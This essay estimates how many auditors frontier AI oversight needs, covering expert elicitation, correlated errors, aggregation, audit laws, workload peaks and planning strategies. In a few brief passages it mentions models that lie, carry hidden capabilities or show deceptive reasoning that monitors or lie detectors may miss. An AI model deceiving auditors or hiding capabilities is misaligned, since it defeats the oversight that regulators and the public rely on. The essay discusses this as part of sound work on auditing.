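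Experts may also answer questions outside their own specialty. The worksheet asked the same people about penetration tests, training data, biological weapons and effects on society, and few people know all of these. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, an elicitation about two flame retardants, the experts complained that the questionnaire had no box for "out of my expertise". They could only tick "very low confidence", which they considered a very different answer. A social scientist who guesses that red-teaming takes 20 people increases the number of answers without adding any knowledge of red-teaming. If only four of the eleven have watched weapons specialists test a model, a planner would do better to use those four answers, even though the range of four answers contains the median for all experts with that experience only 87.5% of the time.

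### How many independent experts are eleven?

A more serious problem is that experts can all make the same mistake. Specialists in a young field read the same few reports, go to the same workshops and move between the same employers. If a widely read report describes an unusually easy evaluation, everyone who relied on it will give estimates that are too low.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every expert's error has the same variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*. The calculation takes three steps:

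1. The average of *n* independent answers has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*.
2. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out.
3. The number of independent experts that would give the same variance is therefore *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For eleven experts with a correlation of 0.3, that is 11/(1 + 10 × 0.3) = 11/4, or about 2.8 independent experts.

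| Experts on the panel | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however large the panel is. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.3, going from 11 experts to 100 adds the equivalent of only about half an independent expert.

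Nobody has measured how correlated AI auditors' errors are, so 0.3 is only an example. A single round of answers can't show the correlation, because a shared error moves all the answers together and leaves their spread unchanged. Measuring it would take many questions with known answers.

Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the differences between their answers reflect only 70% of the error variance. A standard error calculated from those differences would be too small by a factor of √(4/0.7), or about 2.4.

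Correlated errors also make the 93% range less reliable. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.3, the range from the third-lowest to the third-highest estimate contains the true workload only about 66% of the time. The 93% figure still holds for independent answers, but a planner who cares about the true workload should assume something closer to 66%. The figure would be lower still if specialists as a group tended to underestimate the workload.

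A twelfth expert like the other eleven would raise the effective number of experts by only 0.04. An equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it from 2.75 to 3.75 if the planner gave her about a quarter of the total weight, or to 3.2 if all twelve were weighted equally. For an AI audit panel, this might be someone who has run inspections in another industry and knows from timesheets how long they took. These gains assume she is about as accurate as the others, which an outsider might not be.

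### The case for a small panel

The same arithmetic supports using a small panel. With a correlation of 0.3, five experts are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding six more raises that number by less than 0.5. A researcher could reasonably interview five people at length instead of sending a worksheet to eleven.

Small panels are normal in other fields. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, itself a small elicitation, notes that panels of fewer than ten experts are common and that some published studies used three or fewer. Some economic models for health policy rely on one expert because of deadlines, though the field considers this reliance bad practice.

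Guidance on panel size mostly settles on about four to twelve people:

- Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens recommend at least four, according to *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. Hanea and colleagues give the minimum for Cooke's method as five.
- A panel of elicitation practitioners told Knol and colleagues' readers, in effect, to use at least six, and felt that the benefit of adding people drops off beyond twelve.
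- Hanea and colleagues cite simulations and experiments in which 5 to 12 experts were enough for a fairly stable average. Below five, one outlier can move the result a lot, and above twelve, each new person adds very little. For practical reasons, current advice is 4 to 10.
- The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance calls for several experts, according to *Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of 16 guidelines for structured expert elicitation. It has organisers draw up a matrix of the kinds of expertise they need and match candidates to it.
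- Morgan's slides give no number, since his test is whether the panel covers the major perspectives.

Little evidence supports these numbers. The practitioners' range is an opinion. The simulations and experiments measure how stable an average becomes as more people join, but a stable average can still be wrong. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical evidence.

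A panel of eleven fits most of these recommendations and is one person over the practical advice of 4 to 10. Recruiting thirty experts would have helped with comparisons between groups but done little to reduce shared errors or misread questions.

### Discussion compared with a single worksheet

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for finding such misreadings. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

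1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions and answers them alone. For each quantity she gives a lower and an upper limit before her best guess, and states how confident she is that the truth lies between the limits.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the experts one another's answers, usually as a graph, and shares background information. The experts explain their reasoning and agree on what each question means.
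3. Estimate: each expert answers again, alone, and can change as much or as little as she likes.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second answers mathematically, giving every expert equal weight.

The audit worksheet resembles only the first step, because Stein and colleagues describe no discussion or second round. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of research on the sources of foodborne disease, explains that experts who never exchange views stay more independent, but nobody can check whether they understood the questions.

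The worksheet left a lot to interpretation. Its later estimates apply "if high criticality", and the experts may have pictured very different levels of danger. Morgan reports that members of a US government science board's executive committee, a small group of experts, differed by four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability they would call "likely". In a discussion, two experts could find out within minutes that they had different numbers of weapons in mind for the red-teaming task.

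A facilitator can also press an expert to recall forgotten cases. In Morgan's example, a colleague says his drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip when he missed his flight, and raises his maximum to 65. An evaluator filling in a worksheet alone might forget an audit where getting access took an extra month.

Discussion also has drawbacks. Knol and colleagues warn that influential people can dominate a group and that members may feel they have to agree. IDEA reduces this pressure by keeping the second answers separate. In SHELF, another established protocol, the group instead tries to settle on a shared estimate, although later versions allow an average when the experts can't agree.

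After a discussion, the experts have heard the same arguments, so their remaining errors are probably more correlated, but their average can still be more accurate. For example, if discussion cuts each expert's typical error by 30% but raises the correlation between errors from 0.3 to 0.5, the effective number of independent experts falls from 2.8 to 1.8. The typical error of the average still falls by 14%, because each answer is more accurate. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.5 without improving individual answers, the average would become less accurate.

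Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method remotely on questions about natural resource management. Pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved both. This is good evidence for adding a discussion and a second round, but it doesn't show that IDEA is better than its rivals, since Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols properly.

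A full IDEA exercise would take much more of the experts' time than a worksheet. The audit worksheet requires 42 estimates, one for each of 21 tasks under two scenarios. Hanea and colleagues cite *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, which advises that 20 questions a day is reasonable, so the worksheet would fill about two days. Other organisers have asked many more questions a day, and nobody seems to have measured how much this worsens the answers. A planner could save most of that time by limiting the exercise to the four tasks that make up most of the total.

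Consulting experts is fairly inexpensive. Knol and colleagues put the cost of two days of meetings with 12 experts on ultrafine particles at about €20,000, excluding preparation, analysis and reporting. Individual interviews with 12 experts for a study of bacteria in chicken processing cost roughly €50,000, including analysis. Even the second figure is a small fraction of the $300,000 estimated for the cheapest frontier AI audit.

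### Turning eleven answers into one

How a planner combines the experts' answers can matter more than the number of experts. Suppose eleven experts gave these invented estimates for one task, in person-months: 4, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 and 250. The median is the sixth answer, 20. The mean is the sum divided by eleven, about 50. The geometric mean is the eleventh root of the product, about 25, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back to person-months.

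| | All eleven answers | Without the highest | With 500 as the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Mean | 50 | 30 | 73 |

The mean is two and a half times the median, and it depends heavily on one expert's answer. If she misread the question, the median is the safest choice, because it stays the same however extreme her answer is. But she might be the only panelist who has carried out the whole task, in which case using the median would disregard the best answer. The geometric mean is a compromise that suits estimates likely to be off by a multiple, because it treats "half as much" and "twice as much" as equally large errors.

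A planner setting a budget has good reason to use the mean, though. If she thinks each of the eleven experts is equally likely to be right, her expected workload is the mean of their answers, 50 person-months. A budget set at the median, 20 person-months, would fall short if any of the five experts with higher answers was right.

The mean is also the only one of the three that adds up across tasks. Imagine three experts who estimate two tasks:

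| | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Expert B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Expert C | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Mean | 43 | 43 | 87 |

Adding the medians for the two tasks gives 40 person-months, although two of the three experts expect the whole job to take 110. Stein and colleagues published one merged range per task, so readers can't work out what each expert thought a whole audit would take.

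Morgan generally prefers showing the range of experts' judgments to combining them. If experts have very different ideas of how something works, the combined estimate may not represent anyone's view. However, of the 16 guidelines in *Review of SEE guidelines*, nine recommend combining the answers, two imply it and five leave the choice open. Five of the 16, including the IDEA guide, also recommend publishing each expert's answers, which lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer for combining them.

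Morgan objects most strongly to averaging experts' estimates when the result of a calculation doesn't rise in proportion to the input, as with the number of audits a body can complete. If one expert estimates 10 person-months per audit and another estimates 100, a body with 600 person-months a year could do either 60 audits or 6. Averaging the estimates of effort gives 55 person-months and about 11 audits, while averaging the results gives 33 audits. Neither average is much use to someone deciding how many auditors to hire, because the experts disagree about whether the body could cover the whole industry or only a few models.

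## How can audit capacity be planned from such uncertain estimates?

A planner needs to know how many audits there will be and how much work each will take. The number of audits depends on laws and company pledges, most of which don't specify it.

### How many audits will there be?

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have, with their affiliates, over $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York don't require an audit.

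The Illinois audit is mostly a compliance review. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the rules on its safety framework and assesses its internal controls. The audit happens once a year, regardless of how many models the developer releases. The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to test models for weapons knowledge or deception, and such tests make up most of the work in Stein and colleagues' worksheet.

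In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", but doesn't require any developer to hire one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit compliance with California law. Both laws affect who can audit, but neither adds a fixed number of audits.

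Planners can't calculate the number of EU evaluations from the number of model releases, because the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only if the developer's information is insufficient or a panel of scientists issues an alert about systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission gained the power to demand access to models on August 2, 2026. It can fine developers €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

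On August 29, the AI Office took the preliminary step of sending developers binding requests for information on subjects that included independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are satisfactory, few evaluations may follow.

The voluntary commitments are even less specific. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which could mean one short review a year or a full audit of every model. Goyal and colleagues mention federal bills that would require audits, but these are only proposals.

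Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators fill permanent posts, so the number needed depends on the number of developers rather than the number of audits. For example, filling four posts at each of six developers all year would take about 29 people if each person is available for ten months a year. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, so the EU may also be considering them.

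### From audits to staff

The basic formula is:

staff = audits per year × person-months per audit ÷ productive months per person

Suppose six developers each make four major releases a year and a public body audits all 24. The model evaluation tasks in the worksheet add up to roughly 50 to 430 person-months per audit. If each person has ten productive months a year after holidays, illness, training and administration, the body needs 24 × 50 ÷ 10 = 120 staff at the low end and 24 × 430 ÷ 10 = 1,032 at the high end.

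The mean is more useful for a budget. If we take the worksheet's ranges at face value, the tasks have a combined mean of about 200 person-months, which gives 480 staff. The next table starts from that figure and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Staff | High value | Staff | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-months per audit | 50 | 120 | 430 | 1,032 | 8.6 |
| Developers | 4 | 320 | 12 | 960 | 3.0 |
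| Releases per developer | 2 | 240 | 6 | 720 | 3.0 |
| Productive months per person | 11 | 436 | 8 | 600 | 1.4 |

The work per audit affects the staffing estimate most, but only because its range is the widest. Doubling the number of audits has the same effect as doubling the work in each. If the worksheet's tasks vary independently, the 80% interval for an audit narrows to about 100 to 340 person-months, which would require 240 to 816 staff. The top of that range is 3.4 times the bottom, so the work per audit would matter only slightly more than the number of developers or releases. A government can choose how many audits to require, but not how much work a thorough audit takes.

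The staffing range also depends on why the effort is uncertain. If audits differ from one another, large and small ones partly cancel out over a year. The standard deviation is then about 106 person-months for a single audit and 106 × √24, or about 520, for 24 independent audits, against a total of 4,800. The body would need between about 410 and 550 staff in eight years out of ten. But if nobody knows what a typical audit takes, all 24 could turn out larger than expected, and the range stays at 240 to 816 staff. The worksheet can't separate these two kinds of uncertainty. I think the second is larger, because so few audits have taken place.

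If six developers qualify for the Illinois audits and each audit takes as long as the worksheet's governance and security tasks together, the audits would need 28 to 107 person-months a year, or 3 to 11 staff. This is much less than the 480 because each developer has only one audit a year and the auditor doesn't test the models. The number of auditors a state needs therefore depends heavily on how often it requires audits and what they must cover.

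### The EU's staff as a test

The EU is the only jurisdiction here with published staffing figures to compare with the formula. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a Commission vice-president as saying that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. In October 2026, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave a total of around 125. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or include different types of contract.

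Others plan or demand more staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 40 new contract posts in two units. AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter from eight think tanks asking for an increase from 36 to 160 people by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

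| Staff | Full model evaluations a year at 430 person-months | At 200 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (evaluation unit) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 76 (if all 40 new posts went to evaluation) | 1.8 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 160 (the think tanks' request) | 3.7 | 8 | 32 |
| 200 (Voss's minimum) | 4.7 | 10 | 40 |

These figures are upper limits because some of the staff write guidance or read developers' documents. The unit of 36 could not evaluate all 24 releases in the example even at the lowest estimate, but it doesn't have to, since the law lets it evaluate models only in certain circumstances. Two thorough evaluations a year might be enough if most developers cooperate.

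More staff would not prevent every delay. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders. Evaluators still cost money while they wait for access, and the formula counts that time as productive unless the planner subtracts it.

### Why the yearly average is too low

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. An audit body staffed for an average month would have had to audit both models at once, and it could not have carried over its auditors' unused hours from quieter months.

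Suppose each of the 24 audits takes 200 person-months and has to finish within two months, so each needs 100 people. Each of the six developers releases a model every three months, so it is under audit two-thirds of the time. On average, four developers are under audit at once, which occupies 400 people. This agrees with the formula, because 480 staff, each available ten months a year, provide an average of 400 people at a time.

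If the developers choose their release dates independently, the workload varies like this:

| Developers under audit at once | Share of the time | Auditors needed at work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 32% | Up to 300 |
| 4 | 33% | 400 |
| 5 | 26% | 500 |
| 6 | 9% | 600 |

A body with 400 people at work would be short of staff 35% of the time, compared with 9% for a body with 500. The real peaks could be worse, because companies that compete for the same customers probably don't choose their dates independently.

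Shorter audits make the peaks higher. If developers allow only one month, each audit needs 200 people. The yearly workload and the average of 400 people at work stay the same, but six simultaneous audits would need 1,200. All six would coincide only about 0.1% of the time. Meeting demand 90% of the time would take 600 people, compared with 500 for the two-month audits.

The Illinois audits could also bunch together, because the duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. But the audit provision has no deadline for the auditor's report, so auditors could spread the work over the year.

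#### What happens when auditors are overloaded

Financial auditing suddenly ran short of capacity in 2002, when US prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Its clients had to find new auditors, and many went to the four large firms that remained. Hansen, Kumar and Sullivan (2008) used the indictment to study whether overstretched auditors do worse work. Stein and colleagues cite their paper among studies of what makes audits effective.

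Their evidence comes from share prices, which reflect what investors think of a company's audit, not how many errors the auditors missed. Investors might also have worried that prosecutors would find similar problems at other accounting firms, which would lower prices even if those firms had plenty of staff. Counts of missed errors would be more direct and convincing evidence about overload.

The arithmetic of the shortage also applies to AI. If five firms of equal size share a market and one closes, each of the others gets 25% more work. If only three firms can test frontier models, losing one adds 50%. Under the new California laws, the state can cause such a loss by suspending a verification organisation or removing an auditor from its register. According to CalMatters, an auditor facing removal must receive written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. That would give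 its clients some time to find a replacement, though the replacement would still need enough staff to take on the work.

Overloaded AI auditors would probably drop the checks that are easiest to leave out. METR's investigators at OpenAI left some checks undone because their visit was short, and an auditor with two deadlines in the same week would also have to choose which checks to leave out.

### Will audits take more or less work?

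A staffing plan for 2028 also depends on whether the effort per audit changes. Longer test tasks and more frequent releases should raise it, while reusable tests and AI assistance could lower it.

#### Longer tasks

Researchers often compare a model's performance with that of people who attempt the same tasks. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks takes 150 hours if each attempt lasts an hour, and 2,400 hours, or about 14 person-months, if each lasts 16 hours. Someone then has to test the model and read the transcript of each long run to find out what it did. METR's investigators at OpenAI left most of that reading to AI agents, but the published timeline doesn't separate out the hours the investigators spent checking the agents' work, so it doesn't show how much human effort long transcripts add.

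#### More frequent releases

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an interval of about 110 days between major releases. If that is the interval for each developer, each makes 3.3 releases a year, and six developers would need 20 audits a year rather than 24. The 110-day figure dates from 2024, so it shouldn't be used to forecast 2028. The two flagship launches in September 2026 show that releases can coincide, but they are too few to show that releases are becoming more frequent.

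Not all of an audit has to be repeated after each release. Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly the findings of three kinds of internal audit go out of date. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways around its safeguards and developers change its design. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about governance last longest. This order is based on judgement rather than measurement, but it is plausible because companies rarely restructure their boards when they update a model.

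Suppose each developer gets one full audit a year and three shorter reviews that each take a quarter of the effort. That equals 1.75 full audits per developer, so six developers would need 210 staff instead of the 480 needed for four full audits each. The saving disappears if the updates are so large that each review turns into a full audit.

Monitoring between releases takes human time too. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically if they change. Software can detect a change in a model's configuration, but a person has to decide whether it matters. Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how long this would take, but if each developer's system produced 50 alerts a month and each alert took two hours to investigate, six developers would generate about 42 person-months of work a year, which would require four staff.

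#### Reusable tests

Once someone has built a good test, other auditors can run it with little extra effort. California's new law also encourages the reuse of whole reports by directing the state to accept, where practicable, audits that meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere (GovBuddy). An auditor who had already reviewed a developer for Illinois could avoid repeating some of the work.

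But a test can be reused only while it still measures the right thing. For example, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on new kinds of lies. Rebuilding such a detector for each generation of models would use up part of the saving, but the experiment didn't measure human hours, so we can't tell from it how much.

#### AI assistance

AI assistance can save time without saving money. In METR's investigation, the best-documented case from 2026, the $400,000 in computing credits would have paid for 16 person-months of staff at the $25,000 per person-month assumed earlier.

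The largest gap in this evidence is how long people spent checking the agents' output. The investigators' days on site include the checking they did there, but METR doesn't report that time separately. At 15 minutes a page, checking 1,000 pages would take 250 hours, or 1.4 person-months, whereas all the on-site work took 0.8 person-months. A planner who allowed 0.8 person-months for an AI-assisted investigation would leave most of the output unchecked.

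The choice of assistant also affects independence. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* says that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that was involved in the attack. Related models may share weaknesses, such as missing the same kind of deceptive reasoning. Adding a second model from another developer could reduce that risk, but someone would have to resolve disagreements between the two.

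Suppose AI assistance halves the 200 person-months per audit, but checking its output adds back 40. Each audit then takes 140 person-months, and 24 audits need 336 staff instead of 480. If developers also go from four releases a year to six, the number of staff needed rises to 504. The available evidence doesn't show whether automation will save more work than extra releases add, so I would not plan on automation reducing the number of staff needed.

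### Ways to plan despite the uncertainty

#### Hire in stages

A body could hire enough people for the low estimate, record how much work its first audits take, and then decide how many more people it needs. This works well if the main uncertainty is how much work a typical audit takes, because even a few audits are informative about that. If individual audits vary around the average by as much as the average itself is uncertain, on a logarithmic scale, the original estimate carries as much weight as one audit. After four audits, the standard deviation of the estimated average on that scale shrinks by a factor of √5, and the ratio between the ends of its 80% interval falls from 3.4 to 1.7. If the four audits took around 200 person-months each, the estimate for 24 audits a year would narrow from 240–816 staff to about 360–620.

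People can't be hired the moment the estimate improves. Transformer described hiring difficulties at the AI Office before its enforcement powers began, and argued that even 160 people in the whole office might be too few. If a body collects records for a year and then takes nine months to fill its posts, those records will be nine to 21 months old when the new staff arrive. Specialists such as biosecurity experts are scarce, so it makes sense to hire them early, even at the risk of hiring one too many, and to add engineers in stages.

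#### Keep a reserve

Covering peaks with permanent staff is expensive. In the two-month example, a body with 400 people at work would need another 200 when all six developers are under audit. On average it would use only 44 of those 200, so the extra staff would be busy 22% of the time. Outside firms could provide the extra staff more cheaply if they had other work between peaks. The pool of outside auditors that Stein and colleagues propose could serve this purpose.

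The EU already has the beginnings of a reserve. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the AI Office may appoint to carry out evaluations. If all 60 gave four weeks a year, they would provide 55 person-months, about as much as the lowest estimate for one full model evaluation. The panel could be very useful for advice on a single threat but couldn't replace a testing team.

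A reserve may also be unavailable when it is most needed. If two flagship models are released in the same week, every audit body will have extra work at once, and several audit bodies may be counting on the same firm. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the reserve further. According to CalMatters, California will bar people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility as the developer's employees during the previous 12 months. A public body could pay firms a retainer to guarantee a number of weeks, but it would then be paying for some idle time.

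#### Audit the riskiest models first

Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to prioritize the most critical systems. Suppose six of the 24 releases get a full audit of 200 person-months and the other 18 get a targeted check of 20. The total is 1,560 person-months, or 156 staff instead of 480. Prioritizing this way reduces the staff needed more than any other response, and it doesn't depend on better estimates of effort.

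This approach depends on ranking the models correctly, but the full audit is partly how auditors learn which models are dangerous. A model with a hidden capability might rank low because nobody has tested it thoroughly. Developers would also supply much of the information behind the ranking and could benefit from making a model look routine.

A body could reduce this problem by choosing some low-ranked models at random for a full audit. Auditing two a year would add 360 person-months and bring the staff to 192. Each low-ranked model would have a one in nine chance of selection. That might discourage a developer from misreporting, but it would leave most honest mistakes undiscovered, so the targeted checks would still have to be good enough to show which models need a closer look.

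#### Require time records

Governments could replace the experts' guesses by requiring auditors to record their hours. The new laws in Illinois and California require auditors to document other things, but not their hours. In Illinois, the audit report must list the people involved, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers may therefore learn how many people worked on an audit, but not how long they spent on it. In California, registered auditors must keep the documents that support their findings for ten years and state in their report what they were unable to assess.

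The officials who drafted and costed these laws seem to have had no such figures. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the auditor register put the state's costs at $5 million to $10 million a year, including staff to run the scheme but not the work of auditing. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analysed an earlier version of the law on verification organisations, called the costs to the state's Department of Justice "unknown".

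A useful record would list hours by task and by skill, and separate out the time auditors spent waiting for access and checking AI output. It would also state the access level, the computing budget and the tests left unfinished, because the hours are hard to interpret without them.

Auditors might object that clients would use the records against them. If a rushed audit took three weeks, the next developer could cite it to justify offering the same. Firms might also record too many hours if they charge by the hour, or too few if they compete on price. Publishing the hours for each audit could also reveal which parts of a developer's system gave auditors the most trouble.

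Confidential reporting would solve part of this problem. Auditors could report their hours to the regulator, which would publish only totals for groups of similar audits. Illinois already exempts auditors' work papers held by the state from its freedom of information law, so its legislators would mainly need to add a duty to report. But with six developers audited once a year, a published average would cover so few audits that a developer who knew its own figure could guess at its rivals'. The state might have to pool several years of records or share them only with other regulators, and planners outside government would then wait longer for better figures.
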